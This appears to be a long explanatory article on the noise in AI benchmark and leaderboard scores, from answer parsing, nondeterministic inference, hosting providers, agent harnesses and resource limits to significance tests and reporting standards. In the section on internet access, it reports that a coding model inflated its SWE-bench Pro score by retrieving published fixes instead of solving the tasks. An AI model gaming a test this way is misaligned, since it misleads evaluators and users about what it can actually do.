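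Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the team replaced the answer-reading code, a change of three lines, and rescored all 3,751 models. The old code missed answers in unexpected wording and couldn't see that 1/3 and 0.333333 were the same. With the new code, the average model gained 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box, almost tripled theirs. (The new code may have faults too. One example in the announcement shows it reading a boxed 41 as 4, though that could be a typing error.)

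The old scores gave some information about whether a model followed the five examples in its prompt, which included the required sentence. A model that ignores such examples could cause trouble for anyone who feeds its answers into another program. But Hugging Face presented the column as a test of mathematics, and it badly mismeasured the mathematical ability of whole families of models. On the overall leaderboard, the top four places stayed the same after the correction, while some models further down rose 200 places or more.

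## How much do serving software, hardware and agent set-up move a score?

Even with the same prompt and scoring code, a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token at random, favouring likelier ones. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so every run should match.

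In practice, the same model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different answers from sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers shared the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

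A language model's results can vary between runs because the batch size changes. A server processes each user's request together with others that the user can't see or control, and the number in a batch depends on how busy the server is. When there are plenty of requests, each GPU core can add up a whole sum by itself. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the pieces. That changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Many people instead blame cores that finish in an unpredictable order, as in the atomic additions that can disturb training. But a language model's software hardly ever needs atomic additions to generate text, and the lab got exactly the same result when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU.

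The lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they always add in the same order. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Fixing the random seed wouldn't have helped, though it wouldn't have slowed the requests either. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random choice of tokens and has no effect on the arithmetic.

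### From one token to a wrong answer

The Feynman example is harmless because both birthplaces are correct. A changed token matters more in mathematics, where a model may write thousands of tokens of working, each depending on everything before it.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two runs diverging on the same question. In one run, the model's two most probable next words were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and continued from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that hardware and batch size significantly change token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affect those near 0 or 1, so runs will rarely diverge when the model gives one word a probability near 1 at every step.

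Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. AIME'24 has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
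|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The 9.15 is remarkably high. Tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 30 answers was right would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. (Twelve values give only a rough estimate, so the true figure could easily be 7.)

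On MATH500, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, yet the score barely changed, so most of the divergent answers must have been graded the same way. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of the answers diverged, but memory use and running time roughly doubled. Yuan and colleagues also wrote LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference and is nearly as stable.

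### Seeds and machines on small mathematics tests

Many evaluators let a reasoning model sample its tokens at random and average the scores from several runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published AIME'24 scores of 21 models. Some scores average 64 runs, while others come from a single run. Temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, and the evaluations used at least seven different frameworks.

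To measure how much such choices matter, they ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME'24, MATH500 and AMC'23, using 20 seeds for each model and keeping the software and type of GPU the same. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on the two small tests, AIME'24 and the 40-problem AMC'23. The upper end looks too high, because the largest standard deviation in their final results is 9 points. Even 5 points is a lot when one AIME problem is worth 3.3, and they recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. Changing the sampling temperature moved average accuracy by up to 15 points.

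The evidence about hardware is weaker. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and average scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They attribute this to the hardware. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.9, and chance alone will typically put the best and worst of five such averages about 4.4 points apart. A 6-point gap could therefore easily arise by chance, and an 8-point gap is at most weak evidence of a hardware effect.

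Yuan and colleagues' sampling experiment also points to a small effect. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in six set-ups with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. In bfloat16, the standard deviation across set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 when they averaged 64. They attribute most of this variation to limited precision. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 6.3 points between single runs of this model, which would lead us to expect 1.6 and 0.8 from sampling alone. Rounding changes which answers the model happens to write, but it doesn't seem to make an average any noisier than sampling already does. (Yuan and colleagues didn't vary the type of GPU in this experiment.)

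Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, using the same hardware, settings and seeds. They describe the typical difference as 1 to 2 points, but neither of the two comparisons in their table falls in that range. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both frameworks, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Each figure averages only three seeds, so even the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

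### What remained of the training gains

The same team then retested published models under one procedure, with ten seeds for the small tests and three for the others. Developers had made several of these models by training R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. AIME'25 is the 2025 competition.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
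| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these disappeared almost entirely on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement. They suspect that FastCuRL is overfitted to the older tests because its gain on AIME'25 was smaller.

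That seems harsh on FastCuRL. The standard error of the difference between two of these ten-seed averages is about 2 points, so its gain of 7.6 on AIME'24 is very unlikely to be luck, and its gain of 4.7 on AIME'25 probably isn't either. FastCuRL also did at least as well as DeepScaleR on MATH500, AMC'23 and a set of olympiad problems. The paper's opening chart makes real gains look like noise because it shows the new models' gains within the range of R1-Distill's single runs, when an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run.

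Other kinds of training held up better. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH500 score of an untuned model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9%. Training on worked solutions from a larger model gave the clearest gains. One such model, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, up from 12.3% and 7.3% for its base model. Differences that large would remain with almost any choice of seed or machine.

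### One set of weights, many hosts

Most people who use an open-weight model send requests to a provider, a company that hosts the model on its own machines with its own software. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 at each provider. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores from August 2025, before and after some providers made repairs.

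| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Parasail's deficit is one problem out of 30 and may be chance. Azure's was four problems, which is too many for chance with 32 runs. A Microsoft employee confirmed the cause was an old version of vLLM, a program for serving language models, which ignored the request for high reasoning effort and always used medium. CompactifAI sells compressed models that run faster, so it probably served different weights under the same name.

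Epoch AI found a similar fault at Amazon. Requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers, lost their reasoning setting on the way, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels of effort. Some other providers cut answers off early, had lower length limits than they advertised, or refused requests when they were busy. In this experiment, though not in the scores it normally publishes, Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, so the gaps between providers reflect failed requests as well as poor answers. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because evaluators want to test a model soon after its release.

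*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that providers of the same model can differ in accuracy by tens of percentage points on harder tasks, and in price by a factor of up to 8.8. It found that price doesn't predict accuracy, though the expensive providers were faster. The advertised number format is only a partial guide to accuracy. Among the 104 OpenRouter endpoints that *Forty Questions* (2026) examined, declared formats ranged from 16 bits down to 4, and some endpoints declared none. The paper compared each endpoint's one-word answers with those from other hosts of the same model. The audit cost $7.20, so an evaluator could afford a similar check before every test.

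Faulty hosting can be especially damaging when the model has to call tools, because one badly formatted call may stop the whole task. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot AI's official service for its Kimi K2 model. In 4,000 test requests, the official service made 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors, whereas the engineer called the first attempt to run the same model on vLLM "broken".

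### The equipment around an agent

An agent's score also depends on its harness. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The effect of the agent set-up differs from model to model. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. In Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard for version 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% with a harness called Terminus 2 and 65.8% with Google's own Gemini CLI. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 65.6% with Terminus 2 and 65.8% with Gemini CLI. The newer model therefore looks about 8 points worse than its predecessor with Terminus 2, but equal to it with Gemini CLI.

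The computer that the agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official ones. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that went over this amount, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

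Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six limits, from the strict one to none. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points, or about five of the 89 tasks, and cut the share of runs that failed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 0.5%. Tripling the allowance removed most of these failures without clearly changing the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have got the answer wrong anyway. Going from triple to unlimited raised the score by almost 4 points while failures fell by only 1.6 points, so most of that gain must have come from tasks that the agent could now solve by using more memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

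So a strict limit favours agents that use few resources, and a loose one favours agents that use whatever they are given. Either could be a sensible test, but they test different things. Anthropic saw the effect go in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied, and hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it didn't measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

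Terminal-Bench (2026) reports related problems in its revision of 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Eight tasks hadn't allowed enough resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Nine relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark was built. With all the corrections, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gained 12.1 points.

Internet access can matter even more than memory. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, studied SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in public software. It found that in 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the software's later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's lead therefore grew from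 12 points to 19, although neither model had changed. Some of the fall in scores may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

### Agent noise and judge noise

SWE-bench uses tests to decide whether an agent has solved a problem, so differences between repeated runs come mostly from the agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A single run's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

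Other benchmarks, such as LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on everyday tasks with a large collection of tools, use a second language model as the judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

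That is about as much variation as chance alone can produce. If the agent had a 69.4% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. Tasks that always pass or always fail would lower this figure. The measured value is a little higher. With only 23 runs, the difference could be luck, or something may have affected many tasks at once, such as a tool that was unavailable for a whole run.

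The judge's verdicts could easily vary between runs, because for each task it first wrote a new list of points that a good solution should cover and then decided whether the agent had covered them. The same work could pass under one list and fail under another. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's creators recommend. But the agent also started afresh in every run, and Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't separate variation in the judge from variation in the agent.

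The SWE-bench figures allow a rough guess at the agent's share of the variance in the LiveMCPBench scores. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 problems corresponds to about 3.4 points on 95. If MiniMax-M2.7 varied that much, the agent would account for about 40% of the variance, and the judge for most of the rest. The true share could be far from this because the models and tasks are so different. Measuring it would require saving one set of the agent's attempts and having the judge mark them many times, first with a fixed list of points and then with new lists.

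Human experts disagreed with the judge on 29 of the 95 tasks. This is a separate problem, since a judge that made the same 29 mistakes every time would add no variation.

### Which settings the leaderboards print

A row on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, as Snorkel AI reproduces it, gives the model, the agent harness, the organisations behind them, the date, and the accuracy with a margin of error. That is far more than Papers with Code printed, and the harness is probably the most important setting to include. The row omits the provider serving the model, the model's number format and the memory available. The model entry can also be vague. In Snorkel AI's list for version 2.0, the model for the second-placed system, LemonHarness, is given only as "Multiple".

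Reasoning effort is harder to determine. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each pair of model and harness, but warns that some harnesses set the effort themselves or change it during a task, and that an evaluator may be unable to find out what they did.

A benchmark's version number can tell readers about some of the settings that a leaderboard has no column for. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set memory and processing power high enough that they no longer affect the results, and it gives every task a time limit of eight hours. Any later change to these resources will produce a new major version and require everyone to run the tasks again, so a reader who knows the version knows the limits. Because the limits are generous, it matters less how strictly each system enforces them.

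Artificial Analysis publishes the most useful display for hosted models, showing each provider's lowest, middle and highest scores over 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond and 32 of AIME 2025. Readers can therefore compare the difference between two hosts with the variation between runs at a single host. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI promises a similar public table for companies that host its Kimi models. Its tests include AIME 2025 because some faults show up only in long answers.

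Batch size is the hardest setting to report for any model on a shared server. It depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so it can change while the model is writing its answer.

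## When is a lead on a leaderboard larger than the variance?

Readers of a leaderboard usually can't see the seeds, the tuning or the server load behind two rows, but they can work out how large a gap chance could produce. The usual tool is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two independent scores:

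standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two entries are equally good, their scores will differ by more than 1.96 of these standard errors only one time in twenty, so a larger gap is statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

For MLPerf's LoRA benchmark, MLCommons requires ten runs and reports a coefficient of variation of 0.10 at small batch sizes. Each entry's average then has a standard error of 0.10/√10, or 3.2%. The difference between two entries has a standard error of 4.5%, so a gap must be about 8.8% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This estimate treats the runs as independent, doesn't account for dropping the fastest and slowest runs, and assumes that training times vary as much as the number of training samples in the reference runs.

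The 5.3% gap between AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 on this benchmark is below the threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, whether the 5.6% gap exceeds the threshold depends on the batch size. The coefficient there ranges from 0.03 to 0.07, which puts the threshold between 2.6% and 6.1%.

A true difference as large as the threshold can still go undetected. If one system were truly 8.8% slower on the LoRA benchmark, about half of all repeat contests would show a smaller gap. A difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 12.5% here, to have an 80% chance of being detected. For a measured gap of only 2% to be statistically significant at the 95% level, each side would need 192 runs.

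An accuracy leaderboard often has one run per row. With the illustrative spreads from the first section, 0.5 points between implementations and 0.3 between seeds, one row has a standard deviation of 0.58 points and the difference between two rows has one of 0.82. A lead must therefore be about 1.6 points to exceed the variance. Running five seeds per row lowers that only to 1.4. Counting only the variation between seeds would put the threshold for five seeds at 0.4 points. EfficientNet-B7's lead of 0.1 points over GPipe is below all of these thresholds.

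The 0.5 is an assumption, because few leaderboards contain the data to estimate it, though SWE-bench Verified has a little. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports five cases in which developers submitted the same agent harness with the same model more than once. Within each case, the number of problems solved, out of 500, differed by 13 to 116, with a median of 27, or 5.4 points. Some of that must be real improvement, since developers work on their harnesses between submissions. But the median difference is more than half of the 8.8-point range that covers the top thirty entries.

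### Entries that share a test set

Most accuracy leaderboards give every entry the same questions, and that helps a lot. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other:

SE² of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, as an example. Two models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points to be distinguished by their total scores. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

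Wang also offers a rule of thumb from a very large number of model pairs: with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. At 79% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead should be at least twice that, which is 3.6 points or 18 problems.

When answers are simply right or wrong, McNemar's test can compare two models. It uses only the questions that one model passed and the other failed, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 57 questions that GLM-5.2 failed, and GLM-5.2 passed 27 that Sonnet failed. With 84 coin tosses, the typical difference between heads and tails is √84, or about 9. The actual difference is 30, so chance is unlikely to explain Sonnet's lead. The next pair down, GLM-5.2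 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, split 53 to 51. Only two of the twelve neighbouring pairs on that leaderboard differ significantly by this test.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points on 100 programming tasks, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +9.7, so the lead may be due to chance. Opus is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which it outscored on 82 of the 100 tasks.

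Liu and colleagues report the most extreme case, in which McNemar's test separates none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified. These thirty entries span only 8.8 points, so neighbours are on average 1.5 problems apart, too close for any test with 500 problems to separate. Among all 435 pairs in the top thirty, McNemar's test separates 194. On a larger version of the benchmark with 2,294 problems, where scores run from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separates 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs.

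More questions don't always help as much as the formula predicts. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions, yet Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, finds that the gaps between 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in its top ten fall short of the stricter standard of 2.8 standard errors. A model good at one physics question tends to be good at the others, and correcting for this raises the count to 6. Miller found that the same kind of correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%. If so, the true thresholds are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the ones people use.

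Pairing removes only the luck that the entries share. If one laboratory chose a bad learning rate and its rival didn't, pairing doesn't cancel the effect of that mistake. MLPerf can't pair its runs, because the same seed produces different random numbers on different hardware, so it has to rely on repeated runs.

### The best of many entries

All these tests assume that the reader chose which two entries to compare before seeing the scores. In practice, people choose the top entry because of its rank, and entries often reach the top partly by luck.

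If ten entries are equally good and each score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of s, the highest score will on average be 1.54s above the true value they all share. With a hundred entries, it will be 2.51s above. The arithmetic is the same as for picking the best of many hyperparameter settings, but here the whole excess is luck. For one row with a standard deviation of 0.58 points, the excess is 0.9 points with ten entries and 1.5 with a hundred. The top score can therefore rise by more than half a point as the leaderboard grows, even if no entry is better than the earlier ones.

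Real entries differ in quality, which reduces the effect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula:

expected excess of the winner = s · √(1 − λ) · m

The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the quality of its entry, because the entry that ranks first has usually had some luck. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed, the average overstatement is ms√(1 − λ), where s is the standard deviation of the noise and λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. The factor m grows with the number of entries, from 1.54 for ten to 2.51 for a hundred. If half the variance reflects true quality, the best of ten scores is still 1.09s too high on average.

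A reader can't detect the winner's luck by looking for a suspiciously large lead, because the runner-up was lucky too. Among ten equal entries, the second-best score averages 1.00 standard deviations above the true score, so the expected lead is only 0.54 standard deviations.

Correcting for selection requires the number of attempts and the spread of their scores. Papers with Code recorded neither, so the number in a row could be the best of fifty attempts. Papers also often omitted attempts that failed to beat the record, so a reader who counts twenty rows and applies the formula for twenty attempts will correct too little.

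The number of comparisons also matters. Ten entries make 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, about two pairs will still appear to differ significantly at the 95% level. One common remedy divides the 5% error rate among the 45 tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.26. After a similar correction, only 41 of Liu and colleagues' 194 separable pairs remain separable.

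Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflated the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 problems at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranked the 173 entries on that sample, and subtracted the winner's score on all 500 problems from its score on the sample. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, since a smaller sample is noisier than the full set. By this estimate, the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, were 0.9 points too high.

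On the other benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test with only 50 questions. Xu and colleagues' correction seems to work reasonably well. When they picked the leader on half of the questions and rescored it on the other half, its score fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction predicted most of the fall.

They also point out that the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. But 0.9 points is too low a threshold for showing that a new leader was better than the old one. The rule of thumb for that is 3.6 points, and the median increase was 0.8, or four problems. The estimate of 0.9 also covers only luck with the choice of problems, not whatever the teams gained by submitting their best run.

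### How often one method beats another

For researchers who can retrain both methods, Bouthillier and colleagues propose a different test. Train A and B many times, in pairs that share the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds. Then count

P(A > B) = share of pairs in which A scores higher

and calculate a 95% confidence interval for this share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter.

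If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the runs are independent, a method that beats another 75% of the time has a true lead of about 0.95 standard deviations of a single run's score. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 pairs of runs are enough to detect this lead with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives. By the same formula, a method that wins 55% of the time needs more than 700 pairs.

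They compared the rule with two common practices in simulations based on their five tasks. Both accept a method if it leads by a fixed margin, here 2.0 standard deviations of a single result, chosen to match the average improvement on Papers with Code.

| Decision based on | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, same margin | under 5% | about 90% |
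| P(A > B), threshold 0.75, 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging looks useless in the second row because the margin is too large. An average of 50 runs can detect a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, so requiring a gap of 2.0 wastes nearly all of that precision. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary t-test on the same 50 runs would do far better, because it adjusts the margin to the noise.

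Their rule is also more lenient than its 0.75 threshold suggests, because it requires only that this value be plausible. If A wins 33 of 50 pairs, the interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.79 and A passes, although the best estimate of its win rate is 0.66.

Two single results have to differ by about 2.8 standard deviations to be significant at the 95% level, and the average improvement published on Papers with Code was 2.0. The threshold is somewhat lower when the results share a test set, so this doesn't prove that most of those records were luck. But one run gives only borderline evidence that a typical new record was a real improvement.

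The rule doesn't help with models that outsiders can't retrain, such as commercial chatbots. For those, the paired tests on questions are the best available method.

### Rankings on new test sets

These errors are still small compared with the progress that leaderboards have recorded. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, gets 56.5% of ImageNet's photographs right, and the best network in a 2019 comparison got 82.9%. That is a gain of 26 points, far larger than even the threshold of 1.6 points.

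That comparison comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Researchers had by then tuned their networks against the same test photographs for almost a decade, so the rankings might have reflected little more than familiarity with those photographs. The team collected 10,000 new ones by repeating the original procedure as closely as it could, and did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the networks hardly changed. On ImageNet,

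new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point that later networks gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If the networks had merely adapted to the old photographs, their gains would have shrunk on the new ones.

The order did change among models with nearly equal scores. NASNet-A rose from fourth to first and PNASNet fell from first to third. Both scored 72.2% on the new photographs, and their original scores were 0.4 points apart.

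Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, found the same pattern with 50,000 handwritten digits that the makers of the MNIST test set had never distributed. They attribute it to pairing, which means that all the classifiers are tested on the same digits, so an unlucky selection affects them all alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so researchers can compare many more classifiers on one test set before the results become unreliable.

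The results from Recht and colleagues are strong evidence about new test data but much weaker evidence about new implementations. They used the published code for every neural network, and the published weights wherever they could, so the effects of each network's implementation were present on both the original and new tests. They found no public reference code for Fisher vectors, an older method, so they wrote their own. Its top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs with the right label among five guesses) was 17% below the published figure.

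Language-model rankings often carry over too. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on tests originally written in the same languages. The top five models were identical on three of those tests, though agreement was weaker on a test of facts about Sweden. According to the paper, strong models tend to do well at everything, so the agreement may show little about the particular tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on two sets of mathematics problems differed noticeably until every model was given the same preparation for the task.

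Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, show that a leaderboard's order can be mostly stable even when its near-ties are not. On five benchmarks, they kept the half of the questions that least favoured any one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. This reversed only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families, but 31% to 47% of those between models within one point of each other. Random halves of the same length reversed 11% to 25% of the near-ties on four of the benchmarks and, on the fifth, as many as the chosen half did.

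### Which uses need a test

A good leaderboard can be relied on without any calculation to follow a field over ten years or to cut sixty models down to a shortlist of five, because the gaps that matter for these purposes are many times the noise. Ranks are also safer to use than scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet supports conclusions about which network is better much more firmly than conclusions about how often a network will be wrong on other photographs.

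When the top two entries are nearly tied, a buyer doesn't need to know which is better, because picking the wrong one makes very little difference. The buyer can reasonably choose on price or speed. It would be a mistake to pay much more for the leader, or to expect its published score in use. For MLPerf, this means treating a 5% difference between two chips as a tie and a 40% difference as real.

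The sceptics are right to doubt the claim that leaderboards most encourage, that a new method has beaten the state of the art by half a point. One run of each method isn't enough to support it. Fifty runs with different seeds aren't enough either if they all use the same codebase and another team's code would change the score by as much as the lead.

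## What would a leaderboard have to record or rerun, and at what cost?

A leaderboard can deal with differences in implementation by collecting fuller records of each run, having one operator run every entry, giving every method the same tuning budget, or publishing a spread of scores instead of a single number.

| Remedy | Effect on the variance | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller records | Exposes differences in code and settings but removes none | Some work per result, or almost none if software writes the record | How far each difference moved the score |
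| Central reruns | Removes most differences between operators | Every run, plus upkeep of the shared software | Noise between runs, and errors in the shared software |
| Controlled tuning | Removes unequal tuning | Several training runs for each score | How well a method happens to suit the chosen tasks and machine |
| Several runs and implementations | Measures the variance, and averaging reduces it | Multiplies the cost of each entry | Errors and test questions that all the runs share |

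### Fuller records

A useful record doesn't have to be long. The experiments on seeds, tuning and evaluation harnesses point to roughly these minimum fields:

| | Result from training a model | Evaluation of a finished language model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit, library versions, the command that started the run | Harness and version, full prompt, scoring rule |
| Model | Network and starting weights | Exact version, number format, provider or serving software |
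| Settings | All hyperparameters, number format | Temperature, length limit, reasoning effort |
| Data | Training data, how the team prepared it, the data used for tuning | Version of the test, number of questions |
| Machine | Type and number of chips | The same if known, and for agents the memory, time limit and internet access |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried, for the baselines too | Number of prompts or set-ups tried |
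| Score | The score of every run, with its seed | The score of every run, with the answer to every question |

Several shared formats already cover parts of this list. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for AI evaluations, along with a public collection of more than 200,000 results. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks: who ran it and where the result came from, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, the scores, and optionally the individual answers. Few fields are required, because a strict format would exclude most existing results. When two results disagree, as LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores do, the collection keeps both.

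A record of how a score was calculated can stop readers from mistaking a different formula for a difference in model quality. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Batzner and colleagues compare two scripts that calculate it for Llama-2-7B on the same text. One divides the model's total error by the number of tokens before taking the exponential, which gives 5.47. The other divides by the number of words and gives 8.79. The total error is identical, so someone who compared the 8.79 with an older paper's 5.47 would wrongly conclude that the model had been damaged.

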